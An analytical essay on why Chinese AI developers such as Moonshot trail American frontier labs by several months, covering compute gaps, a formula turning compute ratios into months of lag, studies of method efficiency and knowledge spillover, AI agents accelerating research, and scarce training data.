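Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, came closer to the frontier than any Chinese developer had since R1. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes Moonshot's model from the previous year, which has one trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Moonshot trained it on H800s, the same type of chip DeepSeek used, according to InfoQ (2025). Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model in the world.

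K3 does less computation for each token than its parameter count suggests. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of the weights sit in separate blocks, called experts, and only 16 of K3's 896 experts process any given token. All the experts still have to be in memory, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on systems that link at least 64 AI chips.

The same announcement says that changes to the architecture, data and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. Moonshot has attributed this to scarcity. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) quotes its president, Yutong Zhang, as saying in early 2026, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." But Moonshot also scaled up. It raised $2 billion in May, and *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia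 Blackwell Chips for Next Model* (The Information, 2026) reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that it trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, which US rules are meant to keep from Chinese companies. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, said Moonshot had used servers with such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Kratsios also accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's model, though Moonshot credits its architecture.

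#### How good K3 was

K3 lagged by four to five months on Epoch AI's index, and Moonshot conceded that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. scaling01 found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and 24 of them covered vision or agent tasks. None covered hacking, long documents or serious mathematics.

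In hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 outperformed the best earlier open model. It completed a whole attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven.

The size of Moonshot's model also affects how impressive its result is. The chief executive of Cursor, which makes programming tools, has said that Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models are similar in size to Cursor's own 1.5-trillion-parameter model. scaling01 takes that to include Opus 4.8 and argues that Moonshot's model, which is nearly twice as large, should beat it. If that is right, Moonshot caught up with one generation of American models largely by building a bigger model, while the next generation was already in training.

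#### What held Moonshot up

On 19 July, three days after the K3 announcement, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). A shortage of computing capacity had also hurt DeepSeek, and had made K2 slow a year earlier. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, so other companies can run the model on their own chips and meet some of the demand.

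Training had also become a problem for Moonshot, which wants its next model, K4, to be significantly larger. The company rents most of its training compute and prefers suppliers abroad. In November 2026 the US government began to require licences for overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that if the company lost access to overseas compute entirely, the usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more, and that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

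Other Chinese developers are less exposed to US curbs on overseas computing. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than the others on foreign data centres with Nvidia chips.

### The binding input in each case

| Follower and target | Time taken | Main thing copied | Input that probably bound |
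|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Google and Meta, matching GPT-3 | 7 to 23 months | Published design, proof that scale pays | Conviction |
| EleutherAI, matching GPT-3 | Did not succeed | Published design, free software | Compute |
| Baker's laboratory, matching AlphaFold 2 | About 7 months, not quite matched | Outline of the method | Unpublished know-how |
| DeepSeek, matching o1 | 4 months | The idea of training a model to reason | Chips to serve users |
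| xAI, starting from nothing | About 2 years | Published methods, hired expertise | Chips, until Colossus |
| Meta, with Llama 4 | Fell behind | Published methods | Research judgement |
| Moonshot, with Kimi K3 | 4 to 5 months | Disputed | Chips, to train and to serve |

Every entry in the last column is a judgement, because nobody can rerun one of these projects with more chips or better researchers. Some of the evidence also comes from people who benefit from naming a particular shortage. A Chinese company that blames its chip supply makes its models look more ingenious, and an American official who blames smuggled chips strengthens the case for stricter controls.

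The selection of cases is a larger problem. Companies release and write papers about models that work, so six of the table's seven rows describe followers that got close or at least remained competitive. scaling01 raises the same concern about the two fastest-rising Chinese developers, whose risky bets happened to succeed. EleutherAI's shortfall is on record only because a volunteer project has no reason to hide one. A company that shelved a $50 million model, or never raised the money to start, would usually say nothing. Such failures could have had causes that are missing from the table, such as bad data or investors who lost patience. Inflection AI, an American start-up, raised more than $1 billion and said in March 2024 that its latest model was close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff.

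## Why does less computing power mean a lag?

Most of these histories include a chip shortage, but its effects differed. EleutherAI could not finish a model as large as GPT-3, while DeepSeek and Moonshot finished their models but could not serve everyone who wanted to use them. How many months a shortage delays a follower depends on what it would have done with the missing chips and on how fast the leaders' compute is growing.

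### What developers do with their chips

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI systems have automated AI research, lists the main uses of compute as pretraining, the later stages of training, evaluation, experiments, running models internally and serving outside customers.

A shortage of chips for training directly weakens the released model. Synthetic data also takes chips, because an existing model has to write it. A shortage of chips for experiments has a slower effect, because a developer that can test fewer ideas, or test them only on small models, finds good methods later. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that his team had built a 1.8-billion-parameter model for experiments because it could not run all of them on a 7-billion-parameter one. The remark appears in ChinaTalk's translated transcript,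 *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

The newest large use of computing power is internal inference, in which researchers at AI companies run agents that write code and manage experiments for them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of this use at OpenAI at roughly a doubling every month in October 2026, valuing the agents' work at the prices outside customers pay. A developer with more chips can run more of these agents, so a lead in computing power may increasingly turn into a lead in research.

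The most detailed record of research compute comes from a small project, Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. Kyutai, the Paris laboratory behind it, gave outside researchers the logs of 3,534 training runs. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) found that designing and tuning the model took 71% of the compute and training the final versions took less than 4%. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. The remaining 11% went to safety analyses and ablation studies, which remove one part of a design at a time to see whether it matters.

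Those shares leave out the text model that Kyutai built Moshi on. That model had a fairly standard design, and developing it took about 6.5 times the compute of its final training run. For the main speech model, which was new, the ratio was about 40. Moshi has only 7 billion parameters, so these ratios may not hold for a frontier model, but they suggest how much compute a follower saves when someone else has already found a design that works.

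### What the company accounts show

For larger companies, the evidence is the set of estimates by Denain and Wu, shown here with the periods they cover.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

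For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu set the spending in the listing documents against the estimated cost of training the models each company released over a similar period, starting a quarter later because companies pay for a model's compute some months before its release. They calculated each cost from the number of operations in the run:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

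Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour per chip. With those ranges, a run of 10²⁴ operations on H800 chips costs from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of their uncertain inputs to see how much the total costs could vary.

The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the article gives its utilisation as 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. At the lower range, the same training would cost about three times as much.

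A single product also accounts for much of MiniMax's higher share. Denain and Wu estimate that its video model Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This adjustment lowers the share too much, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves the research on Hailuo in the total.

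OpenAI's figure is no more certain. Epoch AI took it from press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The largest final training run was GPT-4.5's, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At the same hourly prices, the low ends of those ranges give a cost of about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion, or between 3% and 24% of OpenAI's research compute spending. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme.

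All three shares are also shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. The study is good evidence that final runs take a minority of research spending at all three companies, but it can't be used to rank the companies by that share.

### Turning a compute gap into months

Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. The leader has k times as much as the follower, and on both sides it grows by a factor of g each year, so k stays the same. L years ago the leader had 1/gᴸ of what it has now. The follower today matches the leader at the time when the leader had 1/k of its present amount, so gᴸ = k. Taking logarithms and converting years to months gives:

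lag in months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

If compute grows fivefold a year and better methods make it three times as productive each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a tenfold gap produces a lag of about 10 months. If the follower alone then finds a threefold gain in efficiency, the effective gap falls to 3.3-fold and the lag to about five months. If effective compute grows only sixfold a year, a tenfold gap produces a lag of about 15 months.

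In the formula, the lag depends on the logarithm of k, so a hundredfold gap in compute makes it only twice as long as a tenfold gap does. This is how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can be months behind them rather than years. Slower growth lengthens the lag because the leader took longer to make the same gain.

#### With current growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year. The yearly gain from better methods is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of almost threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about threefold, from the falling price of running open models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes the later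 stages of training and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold.

The table applies these gains to a tenfold gap, with compute growing fivefold a year.

| Yearly gain from methods | Growth in effective compute (g) | Lag | Lag if the follower alone gains threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3× | 15× | 10 months | 5 months |
| 10× | 50× | 7 months | 4 months |
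| 50× | 250× | 5 months | 3 months |

Most careful measurements in 2026 put the Chinese lag at four to eight months, which is consistent with methods improving either tenfold or threefold a year. If they improve tenfold, a tenfold compute gap explains the lag without the followers having any special advantage. If they improve threefold, the lag implies a gap in effective compute of only 2.5 to six times, so followers with a tenth of the compute must be making up a factor of 1.6 to four by copying, by training on rivals' outputs or through better methods of their own.

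*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research organisation MIRI, comes closer to measuring a follower's position. It estimates how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls after some model first reaches it. For models from 2023 to 2025 it finds a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how the data are combined, and it forecasts about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 200-fold. At 20-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would take about nine months to reach the leader's present level. The estimate probably already includes some of what followers gain by copying, so subtracting a further threefold advantage would count that gain twice.

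#### When a method helps large developers more

The formula also assumes that a new method multiplies everyone's compute by the same amount. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. A follower with a thirtieth of the leader's compute would therefore gain less from the switch, and the 30-fold gap would grow to about 120-fold, measured by the compute an LSTM would need. If frontier methods behave like this, the formula underestimates the lag just after a new method arrives. But these runs were billions of times smaller than frontier ones, and the Transformer may be unusual.

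### How the compute gap has moved

The best data on training compute by country ends in January 2025. Epoch AI compared the ten largest models at each date from Chinese developers with the ten largest from everyone else. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere. At China's rate, it would need about two years to reach the level the others had already reached, which implies a gap of about eightfold. A different fit to the same data gives China 3.5-fold growth and a catch-up time of a year and a half.

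When the two sides grow at different rates, k changes over time. The leader's growth rate then gives the backward-looking lag, and the follower's gives how long it needs to reach today's frontier. If China's training compute had kept growing 2.9-fold a year and everyone else's 4.8-fold, the backward lag would have lengthened by about two months a year. Measured lags didn't lengthen like that, and probably shortened until the summer of 2026. So either Chinese training compute grew faster after January 2025 or Chinese developers got more out of it.

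In April 2026 Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute had widened, though not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in total compute had barely changed. Training compute is an imperfect guide to total compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion.

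The gap in national totals is smaller than the gap in company budgets. RAND put the United States at 77% of the world's AI compute capacity and China at 12% in 2025, a ratio of about six to one. But developers train models on the compute that one company can gather. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses this to explain the short lag in the group's own scenario. In it, the United States has five times China's compute, but China puts two-thirds of its chips into one national project while American chips stay divided among many companies. The leading American project therefore has only 1.5 to two times as much compute as the Chinese one. The formula converts that ratio into a lag of one to three months, compared with three to six months in the scenario.

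#### The leading companies

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip).

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta | 1.0 million |
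| SpaceX AI | 0.6 million |

The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's could be from 1.0 million to 2.5 million. With effective compute growing 50-fold a year, the formula puts Meta just under two months behind OpenAI and Anthropic about one month behind. Differences in release timing hide gaps that small. Anthropic's position near the top shows that compute does not decide the order among these companies.

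OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, so its computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. China has far less computing power at any one site. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. That is about 105,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what OpenAI had in total three years earlier. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so the capacity of one domestic site does not show how much computing power they can use.

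The leaders' spending is still growing faster than most followers' budgets. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than it spent on compute in the first half of the year. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's annual spending was $433 million in 2023 and has since grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

#### What happens if the leaders slow down

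The leaders' compute cannot grow faster than the world's supply for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total.

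Building also takes longer at the leaders' scale. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company waits about half a year if it buys up to $1 billion of chips, two to three years if it needs a $10 billion to $30 billion data centre, and four to five years if it needs a new chip factory. Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027.

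Slower growth in the leaders' compute has two opposite effects on the lag. If their compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold and methods kept improving tenfold, a tenfold compute gap would mean a lag of almost nine months instead of seven. But a follower whose own compute still grew fivefold would halve that gap every year. Small followers wait less for construction, so they could catch up this way wherever they can get chips. For Chinese developers, access to chips depends mostly on export rules.

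### Customers and researchers share the same chips

The gap to use in the formula is the gap in compute that goes into better models, which can be much wider than the gap in total compute. OpenAI spent about a quarter of its compute budget on inference in 2024 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about half in 2025. At the Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin said that American compute might be ten to a hundred times China's. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into next-generation research, whereas at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute", in ChinaTalk's translation.

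Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's total compute and uses half of it for research, while the follower can spare only a fifth of its own. The leader then has 25 times as much research compute. At 50-fold annual growth, the lag is almost ten months, up from seven months for a tenfold gap.

Lin's estimate of ten to a hundred times was an offhand remark and is well above RAND's ratio of six to one for the two countries, but it may better describe the gap between individual companies. Alibaba also has a large cloud business with many kinds of customers, so its shortage may be worse than a start-up's. MiniMax's accounts suggest that research took about 60% of its compute spending in the first nine months of 2025, if its research spending was spread evenly over the year that Denain and Wu studied. Lin's company and the other Chinese developers on stage stood to gain from more investment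 in compute, which the moderator called for at the end.

Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told the same audience that the gap with the United States might be widening. He argued that China's success with open models makes the gap look smaller than it is, because most American models are closed. His company had listed its shares in Hong Kong two days earlier, so he had a reason to sound more optimistic.

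Serving customers brings in money for more chips. Anthropic's annual revenue rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, and it used the growth to sign for more computing capacity with Amazon, Google and others. A follower that turns customers away, as Moonshot did in July, keeps chips for research but gives up revenue it could have used to rent more. In Gan's model of a pause, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress at a given capability, so a follower that takes chips from researchers loses a smaller share of its speed than of its research compute. That relationship is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for a company short of chips.

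## Can better methods make up for less computing power?

A developer with few chips can raise its effective compute by using more efficient methods to get more work out of each chip. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee that efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese AI companies than at American ones, "largely out of necessity". How much such methods help Chinese companies compete with the leaders depends on who else can use them and on the resources needed to find new ones.

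### Two ways to save chips

DeepSeek's best-known saving is in memory. A language model uses attention to relate each token to all the earlier ones. To avoid processing the whole text again for every new token, the software stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token at every layer of the model. In a long conversation these lists fill much of the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, so the chip can serve fewer people at once. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention replaces the two lists with one much shorter list and computes what it needs from that, which takes a little extra arithmetic. If the short list takes a tenth of the space, memory that held ten conversations can hold a hundred.

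Low-precision training also speeds up the arithmetic. Developers have usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers, which can take 65,536 different values. An 8-bit number can take only 256, but it needs half the memory, and chips designed for the format, including DeepSeek's H800s, multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. The danger is that training makes a vast number of tiny adjustments to the weights, and rounding erases any adjustment smaller than the step between two neighbouring values. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications in 8 bits and kept more precise numbers for the steps where rounding does the most harm.

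Other Chinese developers have taken similar approaches. Z.ai adopted a later DeepSeek design that reduces the computing needed for attention by skipping many of the comparisons, and Moonshot built a version of its K2 model to run on 4-bit numbers, according to Chan. American companies and chipmakers are moving towards 4-bit formats too.

Because DeepSeek published its methods, anyone can use them. If a method doubles what every chip can do, a leader with 1,000 chips and a follower with 100 have the equivalent of 2,000 and 200, so the ratio and the lag stay the same. The inventor has an advantage from the method only until its rivals use it in their own training. Leaders can use the improvements that followers publish while keeping most of their own methods secret.

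Epoch AI suggests, though, that leaders tend to stick to proven recipes because a failed training run costs them many times more, while a company short of compute has a reason to risk trying an unusual design that would save a lot of it.

### Compute against "secret sauce"

Measuring how much methods matter requires many models from many developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They estimated each model's training compute by multiplying its parameters by its training tokens and then by six. They then fitted this equation:

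log-odds of a right answer = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The period term measures improvements that the whole field shares. The developer term measures how much one company gets out of a given amount of compute compared with others. This is the "secret sauce" of private techniques, good data and skilled engineers. The remainder contains whatever is specific to a single model.

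The estimate of b is 0.79, which means that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. Dividing the other terms by b shows how much compute they are equivalent to, in powers of ten. The period term for models from mid-2024 onwards is 0.69, and 10 to the power of 0.69/0.79 is about 7.5. So a developer in 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from late 2024.

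Compute itself grew far more. Meta's Llama 2, the best model in the first year of the data, scored 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last period, scored 85%. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. That increase alone predicts a larger rise in the score than the actual one, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute predicted. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to it.

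They also found that some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. The table shows the multiples their coefficients imply for the ten major developers, compared with small developers.

| Developer | Compute efficiency, small developers = 1 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 |
| Microsoft | 61 |
| 01.AI (China) | 23 |
| xAI | 13 |
| OpenAI | 10 |
| Anthropic | 9 |
| Alibaba's Qwen (China) | 7 |
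| Google | 6 |
| Meta | 5 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2 |

The data show large differences in efficiency, but not that a follower near the frontier was more efficient than the leader. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need to be ten times as efficient to match the leader. The companies with the top scores trained small models. Microsoft's were mostly its Phi series, which learned partly from text written by OpenAI's models, and nobody has shown that the same approach produces a frontier model. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had come closest to the frontier by then, ranks last of the ten. OpenAI appears about 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek, although the margin of error is wide enough that there may be no difference.

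The 5,000 figure is the less reliable one, because Llama 2 was the best model of its period only in this dataset. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, four months earlier. Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 came out 19 months apart. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier training runs, compute would have risen about 13-fold in that time, and a shared gain of 7.5 is no longer small compared with that. The growth figure also describes how the frontier moved over time, whereas a follower's position depends on differences between rivals at one date.

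The study leaves out reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The compute figures for several closed models are one website's estimates, but the pattern held without them.

Even among models from the same company, those near the top of the range turned compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Some of this gap reflects models built for particular purposes. Some of it probably reflects how hard it is to know in advance whether a design will work, which gives an advantage to companies that can make several attempts.

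### What a new method costs to find

If discovering good methods took huge amounts of compute, followers would have little chance of finding any. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked this for 36 published pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper.

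Many of the 36 innovations took little computation to develop. Google's researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, with about 4×10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. That is about a hundred-thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates for training DeepSeek-R1. About half of the 36 could have been developed with no more computation than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half with hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result, though testing some of them required many chips at once.

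Barnett infers that US export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of methods in rival countries, but there are good reasons to doubt this. The papers leave out most failed experiments. Even if counting them raised the Transformer's compute a hundredfold, it would still be a thousandth of R1's, so this omission alone doesn't overturn the result. A bigger problem is that researchers usually test a proposed method on small models, and someone then has to find out which of hundreds of promising proposals still work in large ones. Barnett counted those later tests only when they appeared in the paper that proposed the method. The catalogue also omits closed American models and reinforcement learning, where much recent progress has happened.

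Developing better methods is also taking more computing power. Among innovations that used a significant amount, usage grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If that continues, a typical innovation in this group will take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s by 2028. Chinese developers already have many times that much computing power, but they would have to spread it over many ideas.

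#### Methods that pay off at scale

A more serious difficulty for followers is that some methods, like the Transformer, give larger gains to developers with more compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that pretraining methods have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. At those rates, the gap in effective compute between a frontier developer and a small one would widen by two-thirds every year even if neither bought more chips. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute is not small in this sense, so it would fall behind more slowly.

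This could happen because developers test new methods at the size they intend to train and keep the ones that work there. The leaders can run these tests at sizes that followers cannot reach, so they learn first what works at those sizes. This also explains how the Transformer could take little compute to invent while companies with a lot of compute gained most from it. Mertens and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction, with developers of smaller models tending to be more efficient, but that relationship was not statistically significant.

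### How knowledge reaches followers

Methods that spread through published papers are the easiest to trace. Barnett traced 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed five and the other 12 came from elsewhere. The outside share is probably higher, since developers tend to cite their own papers. DeepSeek's efficiency therefore rests largely on research that anyone can read, including the leading developers.

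People who change jobs bring knowledge that papers omit, such as which approaches failed. Epoch AI notes that researchers move from leading companies to followers, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, but also the other way. Academics, who have very little compute, often join the companies with the most. Gossip spreads most easily between people who live near each other, which probably helps the leaders around San Francisco more than anyone in Beijing or Paris.

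The most useful thing a follower learns from a leader may be that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one company succeeds, others put more effort into a problem they had considered too risky. A leader cannot release a product without revealing that it can be made. Knowing this spares the follower doubt and some dead ends, but the follower still has to work out how to do it.

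One study of research spillovers in other industries, cited by Epoch AI, found that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when others working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor stand-in for AI capability, and Epoch AI uses the figure only to suggest that spillovers of this size would not make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

Leading AI companies now publish less. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a review of how fast Anthropic's research was moving, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. A co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that revealing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish acknowledged that the information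 is also commercially valuable, so secrecy would benefit the company regardless of that risk.

### Where researchers come from and what they earn

China does not seem to lack AI researchers. Chan says that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, were Chinese in 2022. The figure comes from a Carnegie Endowment article on whether top Chinese researchers had stayed in the US, so it presumably includes people who work in the US. According to Epoch AI, the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay.

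Pay is probably one reason. Epoch AI puts a junior research scientist's pay at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year. DeepSeek pays 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, 14 times a year, or roughly $100,000 to $200,000 annually. American pay is about twice as high even after adjusting for lower prices in China. The gap is probably larger for the best-known researchers, whom the leading companies pay enormous sums to hire from one another.

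Many of the people China educates go to the United States, but enough remain for DeepSeek and Moonshot to produce methods that American researchers respect. It is hard to tell from this whether more researchers would shorten a follower's lag. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives a hint, reporting a survey that asked the company's staff what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If both answers put a value on the same thing, losing 30% of compute is about as bad as losing 40% of colleagues, and compute is the scarcer input. But the questions were hypothetical, and OpenAI already has excellent staff. A follower has less compute and fewer such staff, so its answers could be different.

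### AI that speeds up AI research

The same agents may become the leaders' largest advantage in methods. OpenAI reports that the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

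This help uses a lot of compute. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000. At those prices, a follower with 500 researchers who each used the median amount on 250 days a year would pay $300 million, about as much as MiniMax spent in total in the first nine months of 2025. OpenAI's real cost is lower than its list prices, but the chips running its agents are unavailable for other work. OpenAI wrote in September, in its first report under the same title, that compute may limit research more as agents remove other obstacles.

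The effect on the models themselves is much harder to see than the effect on activity. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, reports that frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024. That rate is about 17% faster, a far smaller gain than the doubling in the success rate on short tasks. According to the article, the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came mostly from people, although some pretraining researchers developed ideas with an agent.

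METR found a larger effect at Anthropic. Since October 2025 the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but calls that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement.

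If a leader moved 1.9 times as fast and a follower kept its old speed, a lag of six months would grow to almost nine months after a year and more than 14 after two. The gap would widen even if the ratio of their chips stayed the same, though not necessarily at an ever-faster rate. Cunningham of METR and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect is 9% and rising. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, writes that the length of task that agents can reliably handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts had implied.

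Evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show leaders pulling away for this reason. Anthropic's acceleration began in October 2025, but the measured Chinese lag probably shortened until summer 2026. Followers use AI agents too, and the methods that agents help to find can leak like any others. However, the fastest progress METR saw came from models that Anthropic had not released. Followers can't rent those models, and the public scores used to measure the lag don't include them.

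## What training data do followers lack, and can a stronger model supply it?

Followers can get most of the text that the leaders train on, but they lack material for the later stages of training, after a model has learned to continue text. One way to get it is to have a stronger model write it.

### Common data and scarce data

Developers everywhere start from much the same web pages. They usually begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, according to Interconnected, a technology blog whose writer toured China's leading AI laboratories in 2026. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on that model, describes the pretraining data of the underlying V3 model as 14.8 trillion tokens of ordinary web pages and e-books. Collecting more of this text is unlikely to put anyone ahead because, as Hindustan Times reported, developers have used up nearly all the text on the internet.

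According to Interconnected, China has an advantage in data on manufacturing and supply chains, but not in the general knowledge that a frontier model needs. Many people think China has an advantage in data overall because its large population generates so much of it.

Solutions written by experts are much scarcer. American developers pay millions of dollars to companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire software engineers and management consultants to label and evaluate data. Interconnected found no comparable industry in China. One team there had tried local suppliers and decided their work wasn't good enough to be worth the money. This is one visitor's impression, but it comes from people who had tried to buy the data.

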